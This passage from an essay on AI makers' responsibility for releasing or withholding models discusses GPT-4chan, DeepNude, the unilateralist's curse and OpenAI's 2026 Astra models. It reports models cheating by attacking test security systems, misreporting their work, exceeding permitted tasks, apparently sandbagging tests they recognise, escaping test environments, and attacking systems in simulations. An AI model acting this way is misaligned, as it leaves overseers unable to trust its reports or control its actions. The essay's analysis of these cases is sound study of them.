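Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, finds the same gap in responsibility in war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He would blame the programmers only if they had been negligent. If the manufacturer had disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the officer who sent it into battle took on the responsibility. But the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame that officer. Nor can anyone hold the aircraft responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished.

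Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. Champagne and Tonkens reply in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapons do. The victims' families would then have someone to hold to account, though accepting responsibility would give that person no more control over the aircraft.

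The gap is a smaller problem for decisions about release than it first appears. A company that sells learning elevators can't control which passenger will have to wait, but it can decide whether to sell them. Matthias grants in a footnote that the company might be responsible for selling them if the manual did not properly explain the dangers. Similarly, LIEBOT's makers knew they could no longer predict its answers, but they still decided who could use it.

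Matthias also thinks society can't do without learning machines. One of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. Patients there may reasonably accept some errors that are nobody's fault. This argument is much weaker for a machine designed to lie or cheat, since few people depend on one.

### What should makers foresee?

Some scientists have claimed that their work excuses them from thinking about its consequences. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientific freedom was essential and that limits on what scientists could study were unthinkable. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, answers that nobody values knowledge that highly. Parents would not hand over their children for biochemical tests, even if that were the best way to learn how a chemical affects the body.

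Douglas admits that a job can sometimes excuse people from an ordinary duty. Defence lawyers needn't report their clients' past crimes, but only because other people have the job of uncovering them. Nobody in science has the corresponding job of considering the consequences of research. Someone could take it on, but they would need to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, which would leave scientists with almost no freedom. She concludes that scientists who want to keep their freedom must consider the consequences themselves.

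She therefore holds them to the same standards as everyone else. A man who burns off a dry field without thinking about how to control the fire is *negligent*. If he knows that the fire may spread and lights it anyway, without a good enough reason, he is *reckless*. Either way, he is responsible for the damage to his neighbour's property.

Courts and philosophers often ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is easier to answer for scientists than for most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, for example, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth, a risk that people outside the project could hardly have known to ask about. Hans Bethe investigated and found that such a reaction was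 impossible.

By this standard, makers should foresee more as their field learns more. A team that fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 could hardly have expected it to start praising violence. But this effect, called emergent misalignment, is now well known, so a team that released such a model today without checking for it would be negligent. Publishing research on a danger therefore gives other makers more responsibility as well as useful information.

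If Yannic Kilcher was at fault for releasing GPT-4chan, he was reckless rather than negligent, because his own documentation warned of offensive text and so he had plainly foreseen the main danger. Whether he was reckless depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Douglas points out that a driver may be right to speed through a city with a badly injured passenger, but not for fun. Similarly, GPT-4chan's value to researchers would have to justify its release.

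Upworthy Science's *Who’s Responsible If a Scientist’s Work Is Used for Harm?* limits makers' responsibility to unintended uses that are plausible and easy to foresee, and calls for the most care where the harm would be severe. Without that limit, makers could object that they can always foresee some misuse, since a determined person can hit somebody with almost anything. Some cases are still borderline, but the medicine chatbot isn't, because anyone who trains a model to give convincing false answers about doses can see what a malicious person might do with it.

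*The Responsible Scientist*, a review of Forge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes looking back at who was responsible for an event from looking forward to what scientists should do next. Makers considering a release need to look forward. They have to decide before they know whether anyone will be hurt, and if they take a reckless risk, they have been careless even if, by luck, nobody is hurt.

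### Does a misuser's free choice clear the maker?

If a fraudster chooses to use a published model to rob pensioners, its makers may share some of the responsibility. Upworthy Science's essay makes a similar argument about researchers who make viruses more dangerous. If somebody released such a virus on purpose, that person would deserve the most blame, but the scientists who developed the method might deserve some too, especially if the misuse was easy to foresee.

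This seems right. Suppose a chemist sells poison to a man who has just said he will use it on his wife. The man chooses freely, but few people would call the chemist innocent. A shopkeeper who sells rat poison to thousands of customers is much less to blame, even if he suspects one of them might use it on a person. Most of his customers want to kill rats, and he has no good way to identify a would-be murderer.

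Most makers who publish a general-purpose model are more like the shopkeeper. The developers of DeepNude were closer to the chemist, because the ordinary use of their program was to make fake nudes of women without their consent. They didn't need to know any particular customer's plans.

Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, thinks makers can do little about a person determined to misuse their technology but should protect people who use it in good faith. He gives the example of a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while using computer assistance in conditions it was not designed for. One American agency found no safety defect, which implied that the driver was responsible. A second found that the automatic controls had played a major role, partly because the car let him use them where they were not meant to work. A better safeguard might have saved him despite his choice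 to use them there. Dent is too pessimistic about deliberate misuse, at least before release, when makers can still withhold the weights.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that modern work is spread across people and technology that affect one another, and that it is harder to say who was responsible when the system is more complex. If somebody used GPT-4chan to harass a teenager, the contributors would include the people who wrote the original posts, whoever published them as a dataset, the makers of GPT-J, Kilcher, and the user who put a copy of the model on the Internet Archive.

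It is fairer to judge each person involved by what he knew and what he could reasonably have prevented than to divide a fixed amount of blame among them all. If blame were divided that way, each could reduce his share just by involving more people. GPT-J's makers had published a model with many ordinary uses. Kilcher had trained it to imitate a hateful message board, so he had much more reason to expect this harm. The person who uploaded the copy of Kilcher's model knew that Hugging Face had just blocked the original.

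Some precautions can't be taken by one researcher alone. Douglas (2014), in *The moral terrain of science*, asks whether each responsibility falls on the individual scientist or the scientific community. For example, a student can't run a scheme for vetting people who want her model, but her field could set one up. Until it does, she can reasonably say she has fewer safe options, though she could still keep the model to herself.

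Makers are responsible for releasing a machine even if, as they sometimes argue, someone else would have released the same thing. Similarly, a getaway driver isn't innocent just because the gang had another driver ready. A maker can therefore deserve some blame even when withholding the machine would have saved nobody.

### Building, publishing, deploying and warning

Publishing a machine is only one of the things for which its makers may have to answer.

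| What the makers do | What they mainly answer for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build a machine | Accidents, leaks and escapes that they could have prevented | OpenAI's unreleased models got out of their test environment |
| Publish it | Foreseeable misuse that publication makes easier | Kilcher put GPT-4chan's weights online |
| Deploy it | What it does to the people it meets | Kilcher's bots wrote 30,000 posts on 4chan |
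| Fail to warn people | Harm that they could have avoided had they known | A company sells elevators that learn without explaining the dangers |

The responsibility argument is mainly about publishing. A laboratory that accepts the argument and withholds a machine still has to keep the machine secure. Makers who deploy a machine usually share the blame with fewer people than makers who publish one. A stranger who misused GPT-4chan's weights would be at least as responsible as Kilcher, but Kilcher himself decided to run his bots on 4chan.

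A clear warning may not be enough to justify releasing a machine if its buyers can't assess it. On Sparrow's account, a manufacturer that admits a weapon's limits passes responsibility to the army that uses it. But an army can employ engineers to examine a weapon, while many software buyers have nobody who can do the same. Dent says that government agencies generally aren't qualified to assess the decision-making systems they buy. Two researchers sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 American states about their predictive software, and only one body could explain what algorithms it used and how they had been developed.

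Warnings are even less useful against people who want to do harm. The warning in GPT-4chan's documentation would have made the model more attractive to a troll, and the people he went on to insult would never have seen the warning.

### When withholding does the harm

The public lost very little when LIEBOT was withheld, but it can lose much more when a helpful machine is withheld. Suppose a laboratory has built a chatbot that responds to suicidal users better than the chatbots they already use. Each month, 1,000 of these users write to the existing chatbots, and 200 get a bad answer. The new chatbot would give a bad answer to only 50. If the laboratory keeps it private for six months, 900 more people get a bad answer than if it had been released, assuming that all the users would have switched to it. Not every bad answer leads to a death, but some of these people might have called a hotline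 if the chatbot had given them the number.

GOODBOT's makers set out to solve a problem like this one, but the informal test that inspired them is now more than a decade old. A laboratory would have to compare its chatbot with the models people use today, because withholding it would do little harm if those models already answered well. The laboratory would also need to test its chatbot carefully before claiming that it was better. Delaying release to run those tests is easier to defend than delaying it after they have shown that the chatbot helps.

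In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons argue that ethics requires taking the best available action, not just avoiding harm. For instance, a robot looking after a small child might be right to push him over to stop him running in front of a car. They also point to the shortage of carers for the elderly. They would rather have a robot help an old woman stay in her own home than leave her with nobody, provided its makers can ensure that it behaves ethically.

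A critic could reply that failing to help is not as bad as doing harm. The laboratory didn't make anyone suicidal, and few people think that researchers must give away everything that might be useful. This is a reasonable defence for a small university group with no money to run a public service. The defence is weak for a company that offers a chatbot to millions of people, knows that it answers suicidal users badly, and keeps a better version to itself, because that company is supplying the bad answers.

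Douglas's standards also apply to withholding a machine. A laboratory that withholds its chatbot without considering who will go without it has overlooked an obvious consequence, much like the man who lit the field without thinking about the wind. Releasing everything could still be wrong, since a stranger could use the chatbot to harm the people it was built to help. The laboratory could avoid most of this danger by letting people use the chatbot online while keeping its code and its list of warning signs private.

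### What professional codes ask of makers

The best-known code for people who work with computers is the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which the Association for Computing Machinery updated in 2018. The ACM intends it for students as well as practitioners, so it covers a student who trains a lying chatbot for her thesis. The code also serves as a basis for remedying violations.

*Linux.com*'s summary, *ACM's Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals*, quotes the Code's aim of minimising threats to health, safety, personal security and privacy. Professionals should also avoid causing "unjustified physical or mental injury". The word "unjustified" leaves makers to weigh harm against benefits, as Douglas does. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), companies and their staff should reduce the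 ill effects of a technology and, where they can't, refrain from marketing some products.

This supports withholding some machines, but only after makers have tried to make them safer. Another provision of the Code could favour release: when the interests of different groups conflict, professionals should give more attention and priority to the needs of the less advantaged. Suicidal users are about as vulnerable as any group a chatbot serves, so a laboratory that kept a better chatbot from them would need to justify that decision.

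Becker (2018), in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics*, calls the update much needed but complains that too few people had discussed the changes to the code's central principle on avoiding harm.

The British rules for robotics are stricter about design. They forbid designing robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security. A maker who followed this rule would have no such machine to withhold. The rules also forbid designing robots deceptively to exploit vulnerable users, who should always be able to find out what a machine really is. LIEBOT's growing nose would probably satisfy that rule, but a secret Munchausen machine on a health website would break it.

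Boden and colleagues were much less certain about publication. They all favoured open-source software, but they wondered what would happen if "script kiddies", unskilled hackers who rely on other people's programs, got hold of robots. They decided they needed help thinking about whether to limit what is openly available. They meant their rules to inform debate rather than serve as strict laws, so a roboticist unsure whether to publish her code would not find the answer in them.

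### Does responsibility mean withholding?

Even if makers can foresee serious misuse and would contribute to it, it doesn't follow that they must withhold the machine, because a less restrictive precaution might prevent most of the harm. The responsibility argument therefore also needs the premise that no such precaution would work nearly as well as withholding the machine.

Douglas gives an example where that premise was false. In the 1970s, scientists worried that new techniques for recombining DNA might be dangerous. They paused their work, met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks, and resumed after finding ways to make the risks acceptable. She thinks the vast majority of research should go ahead, though scientists may have to change how they do it. She would consider forbidding the pursuit of some knowledge only in very unusual circumstances, for example if people could use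 it only for terrible harm.

With the extra premise, the argument is convincing for DeepNude. Its developers could easily have foreseen the harm, women had no good way to protect themselves, and no safeguard could have made the program decent without removing its main function. For the chatbot that lies about medicines, the argument supports withholding the weights and the false answers, but not the paper.

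The argument applies to moral machines too. BESTBOT's makers foresaw the danger of its face recognition, so they would have good reason to keep the code private. They could still offer the chatbot as a hosted service, but they would then be responsible for running it properly, including keeping the emergency numbers up to date and making sure it worked at all hours.

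## Who should decide what is withheld?

Yannic Kilcher needed nobody's permission to release GPT-4chan. Makers usually decide for themselves what to publish. This has some merit, since they know the machine best and share responsibility for what people do with it. But several groups can often build the same machine, and the public gets it as soon as one of them releases it.

### Twenty careful groups and one release

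Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the resulting problem the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that 20 university groups have each trained the chatbot that lies about medicines, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Every group wants to do the right thing, but each makes up its own mind and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that release would be beneficial. If p is that chance and N is the number of groups, the chance that at least one of them releases the machine is

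1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

If any of 20 groups can release a chatbot that should be withheld, and each independently judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, the public gets the chatbot about 64 per cent of the time. With 50 groups the figure would be 92 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent with 20 groups, each group would have to cut its chance of error to about a quarter of one per cent.

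Bostrom and colleagues assume that each group estimates the value of a release with a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. A group is therefore more likely to mistake a mildly harmful release for a beneficial one than to make the same mistake about a disastrous one. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each group has about a 16 per cent chance of making this mistake, and with four groups the chance that at least one goes ahead with the release is about 50 per cent.

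The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In the same way, the group that releases a machine is likely to be the one with the most optimistic estimate. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

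The figure of 64 per cent is correct only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that read the same papers and go to the same conferences will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would probably be lower. It would fall to 5 per cent if all 20 groups always reached the same verdict.

### What a careful group can do

The groups could pool their evidence, and the most optimistic one might then learn why the others had decided against release. But a group may not know who else has built the machine, and it can't easily ask around without revealing how the machine works, which may be the information they disagree about releasing.

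A group that can't consult the others can still correct its own judgement. It should estimate the value of release on the assumption that every other group has decided against it, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case, measuring benefits in units of a typical error. A group on its own should release if its estimate is above zero. If there are two groups, each should release only if its estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often make this correction in practice, because it requires a lot of calculation and the value of a real project is rarely a single number.

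The group could also keep its opinion but defer to a law, a professional custom or a majority vote, a policy Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because one person is as likely to be too cautious as too bold. But nobody would accept that rule, and a majority vote is also better because a few wild estimates can't swing it. If a vote is impossible, each group can imagine one and release the machine only if it thinks most of the others would agree.

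It is harder to say who should vote. A vote limited to groups that can build the machine leaves out researchers who never learned to build it because they thought it was a bad idea. For the medicine chatbot, it also leaves out the patients.

### When one objector can stop everything

Requiring everyone to agree would prevent rash releases, but it could also block useful ones. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a veto over a useful machine, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to it. By the same formula, they will block it 64 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a reversed form of the same curse, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A group that wants to block a release on its own therefore has as much reason to doubt its judgement as one that wants to go ahead. If the machine were the better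 chatbot for suicidal users, a mistaken veto could lead to deaths.

History provides another reason not to defer too readily. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past progress often came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post written in reply, goes further, claiming that in most areas acting alone does far more good than harm. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It adds that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and conformity already hold people back, so a principle of deference would mostly slow progress.

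Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think scholars used to be too deferential, while modern science rewards originality, so the unilateralist's curse may do more damage now.

The examples also differ in how easily people could have corrected a mistake. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. A researcher who disagrees with her field should therefore feel free to say so and to publish unpopular arguments, but she has much more reason to defer to the field about uploading a dangerous model.

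### What researchers told a survey

Deferring to the field requires some idea of what its researchers think. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. They wrote to 3,030 researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. At the time, OpenAI had released three of the four versions of GPT-2.

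Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. In the question, review meant a strong norm or policy of having serious, informed discussions about the ethics of publishing, so someone could support it without wanting to give the reviewers a veto.

The researchers also rated how openly people should share different parts of their work. 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. On average, respondents still thought researchers should be encouraged to share their models. But a maker who published a paper and withheld the weights would not have broken a rule that most of the field accepted.

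The surveyed researchers also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, and the European Union scored 1.98. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft scored higher than most technology companies. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military only 0.73. Zhang and colleagues point out that the top-rated neutral scientific bodies had little part in developing or managing AI.

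The survey is a weak guide to opinion today because it predates ChatGPT and its respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. People who already took an interest in AI safety were also more likely to favour review. Still, practice moved in the direction the majority wanted. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to describe the wider impact of their work, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds after advisers examined them. Rejected authors could still post their papers elsewhere, so the conference decided only what would appear under its own name.

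### Two decisions at OpenAI

A conference has even less say over the largest models, because their owners can sell them without its approval. In September 2026, OpenAI made two decisions about closely related models for quite different reasons.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release the model, but at first reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers. Two days later, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that ordinary paying customers would get the model within days, without its most powerful cyber functions.

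OpenAI made that restriction because malicious users might use the model to attack other people's computers. It treated the risk of the model doing harm on its own as a separate danger, and its results on that were encouraging. In one set of tests, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

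On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back.

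In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up whenever a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the fault may have come partly from an improvement customers would have liked.

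GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills are a dual-use problem, while GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like an immoral machine that training produced by accident. A company can vet customers and give the honest ones a powerful hacking tool. Vetting helps much less if the model misreports its work, because it will mislead an honest customer as easily as a criminal. It was therefore reasonable to restrict part of GPT-6 Astra and to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

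### The model that followed

OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, shortly after OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems following a pause. OpenAI had cut off those systems' internet access in the meantime.

| Model | What OpenAI did in 2026 | Main reason for the limits |
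|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released it in September, with its strongest cyber functions reserved for selected testers | Users might attack computer systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the release planned for October | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its work |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released it in November, with tighter cyber limits | Users might attack computer systems, and the model was better at helping them |

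In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra managed to run code of its own choosing in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives these figures and reports that OpenAI tightened its default restrictions in response. The company admits that these restrictions, meant to hinder attackers, also hamper some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work.

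The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card (its published safety report), which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Problems with how the earlier GPT-6.1 Astra reported its work were one of the two reasons Jain gave for withholding it.

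This doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have misled users far more often or about more serious things, and it also exceeded its instructions. But checking whether the company applied the same standard to both models would require their results on the same tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is more oversight than Kilcher had, but all the reviewers belong to OpenAI or its foundation.

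CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who formerly advised President Trump on AI, wants companies to manage any safety risks themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants outsiders to evaluate the models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has endorsed the idea. Sacks's position would be more convincing if only the companies and their customers bore the risks, but Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

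### How outsiders can check

Outsiders can start with what a company publishes. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, uses GPT-6 Astra's system card to dispute the company's conclusions, and argues that some apparently well-aligned behaviour could be a warning sign. This kind of criticism requires a published system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes its reports as accounts of how deployed models perform, so a model that is never released may get much less documentation. What the public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra comes largely from a short statement by Jain and from what newspapers learned about the tests.

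Outsiders learn more if they can test the model themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by the independent organisation Apollo Research and by Britain's government-run AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but an AISI study found that it misbehaved more often than its two predecessors. According to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026), it spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations at significantly higher rates. AISI published the study on the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

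Both results could be right, because the tests were different and a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. That is a good reason to have someone outside the company choose some of the test situations. But AISI's study appeared more than three weeks after the model's release, so most customers had to decide whether to trust the model before they could read the study.

AISI has also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public can't use, which shows that a company can let outsiders examine a dangerous version without giving it to everyone. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian, describes the test. The task was to obtain an encrypted version of the administrator's password from a simulated company network that specialists had taken five months to build. With its cyber safeguards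 switched off, the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network was simpler than a real one and had no security team watching for intruders, so the test could not show whether the model would have escaped notice.

Testers may disagree about what a model can do. thezvi compares the results of testing GPT-6.2 Astra on biological threats. On OpenAI's tests, it did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra at the "High" level of danger and slightly better at the "Critical" level above it. Among outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. He suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. His evidence is indirect, but the system card reports more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. If he is right, even an honest company and an independent tester could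 both underestimate what a withheld machine can do.

A university group can't expect AISI to examine its lying chatbot. Partnership on AI suggests a shared pool of technical specialists, social scientists and representatives of the people affected, who would advise on difficult cases and sign strict confidentiality agreements. The agreements would make it easier for companies to take part, but they would also stop an adviser from warning the public if a company ignored her advice, unless they included an exception.

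### Does secrecy pay?

Companies have commercial reasons to keep a model's weights and methods secret whether or not the model is dangerous. Secrecy prevents rivals from copying them and means customers have to keep paying for the hosted service. A company that says it withholds them for safety may be telling the truth while also protecting its business.

Shelving a finished product is harder to explain as a way to make money. OpenAI announced its decision the day before its annual developer conference, and it gave up an autumn launch while competing with Anthropic. But businesses would not have been pleased with an assistant that exceeded its instructions and hid what it had done, and the company also had a reputation to repair after a summer of security incidents. Its motives were probably mixed, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

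People outside a company can look at exactly what it withholds. Fear of misuse could justify keeping the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra private, but it is a poor reason for withholding a summary of how often the model misreported its work. A criminal could do little with that figure, while other companies could use it to check whether their own models had the same fault. Commercial pressure can also push a company toward release, because if it delays to make a product safer, a competitor may launch a similar one first.

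### What the law leaves to researchers

A government could settle some of these questions by law. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves most research decisions to researchers. Article 2 exempts systems and models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development on other systems before they reach the market or enter service. A university can therefore train a chatbot to lie, study it and keep it without meeting the Act's requirements, though it must still obey other laws, such as those on data protection.

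The exemption ends when the machine leaves research. If the university licensed its chatbot to a company that put it on a health website, the Act's ordinary rules would apply, including a ban on certain deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. Makers must also ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A lying chatbot that posed as a human doctor could violate both rules.

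The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Bendel lent LIEBOT to about fifty people who asked by email, and lawyers could disagree about whether a similar trial today would count as a real-world test. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face doesn't fit the definition well, because nobody intended it.

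It is also unclear when the Act covers weights published for free. The Act treats a machine as on the market when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company that gives away a model to attract customers would probably meet that test, but a student who uploads her thesis project might not. The Act has lighter rules for free and open-source systems, but these systems are still subject to the bans and to the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

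Even a stricter European law would leave the unilateralist's curse in place between countries. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if every nation makes its own rules, the one with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. A student in that country could legally upload the weights, and people in other countries could download them.
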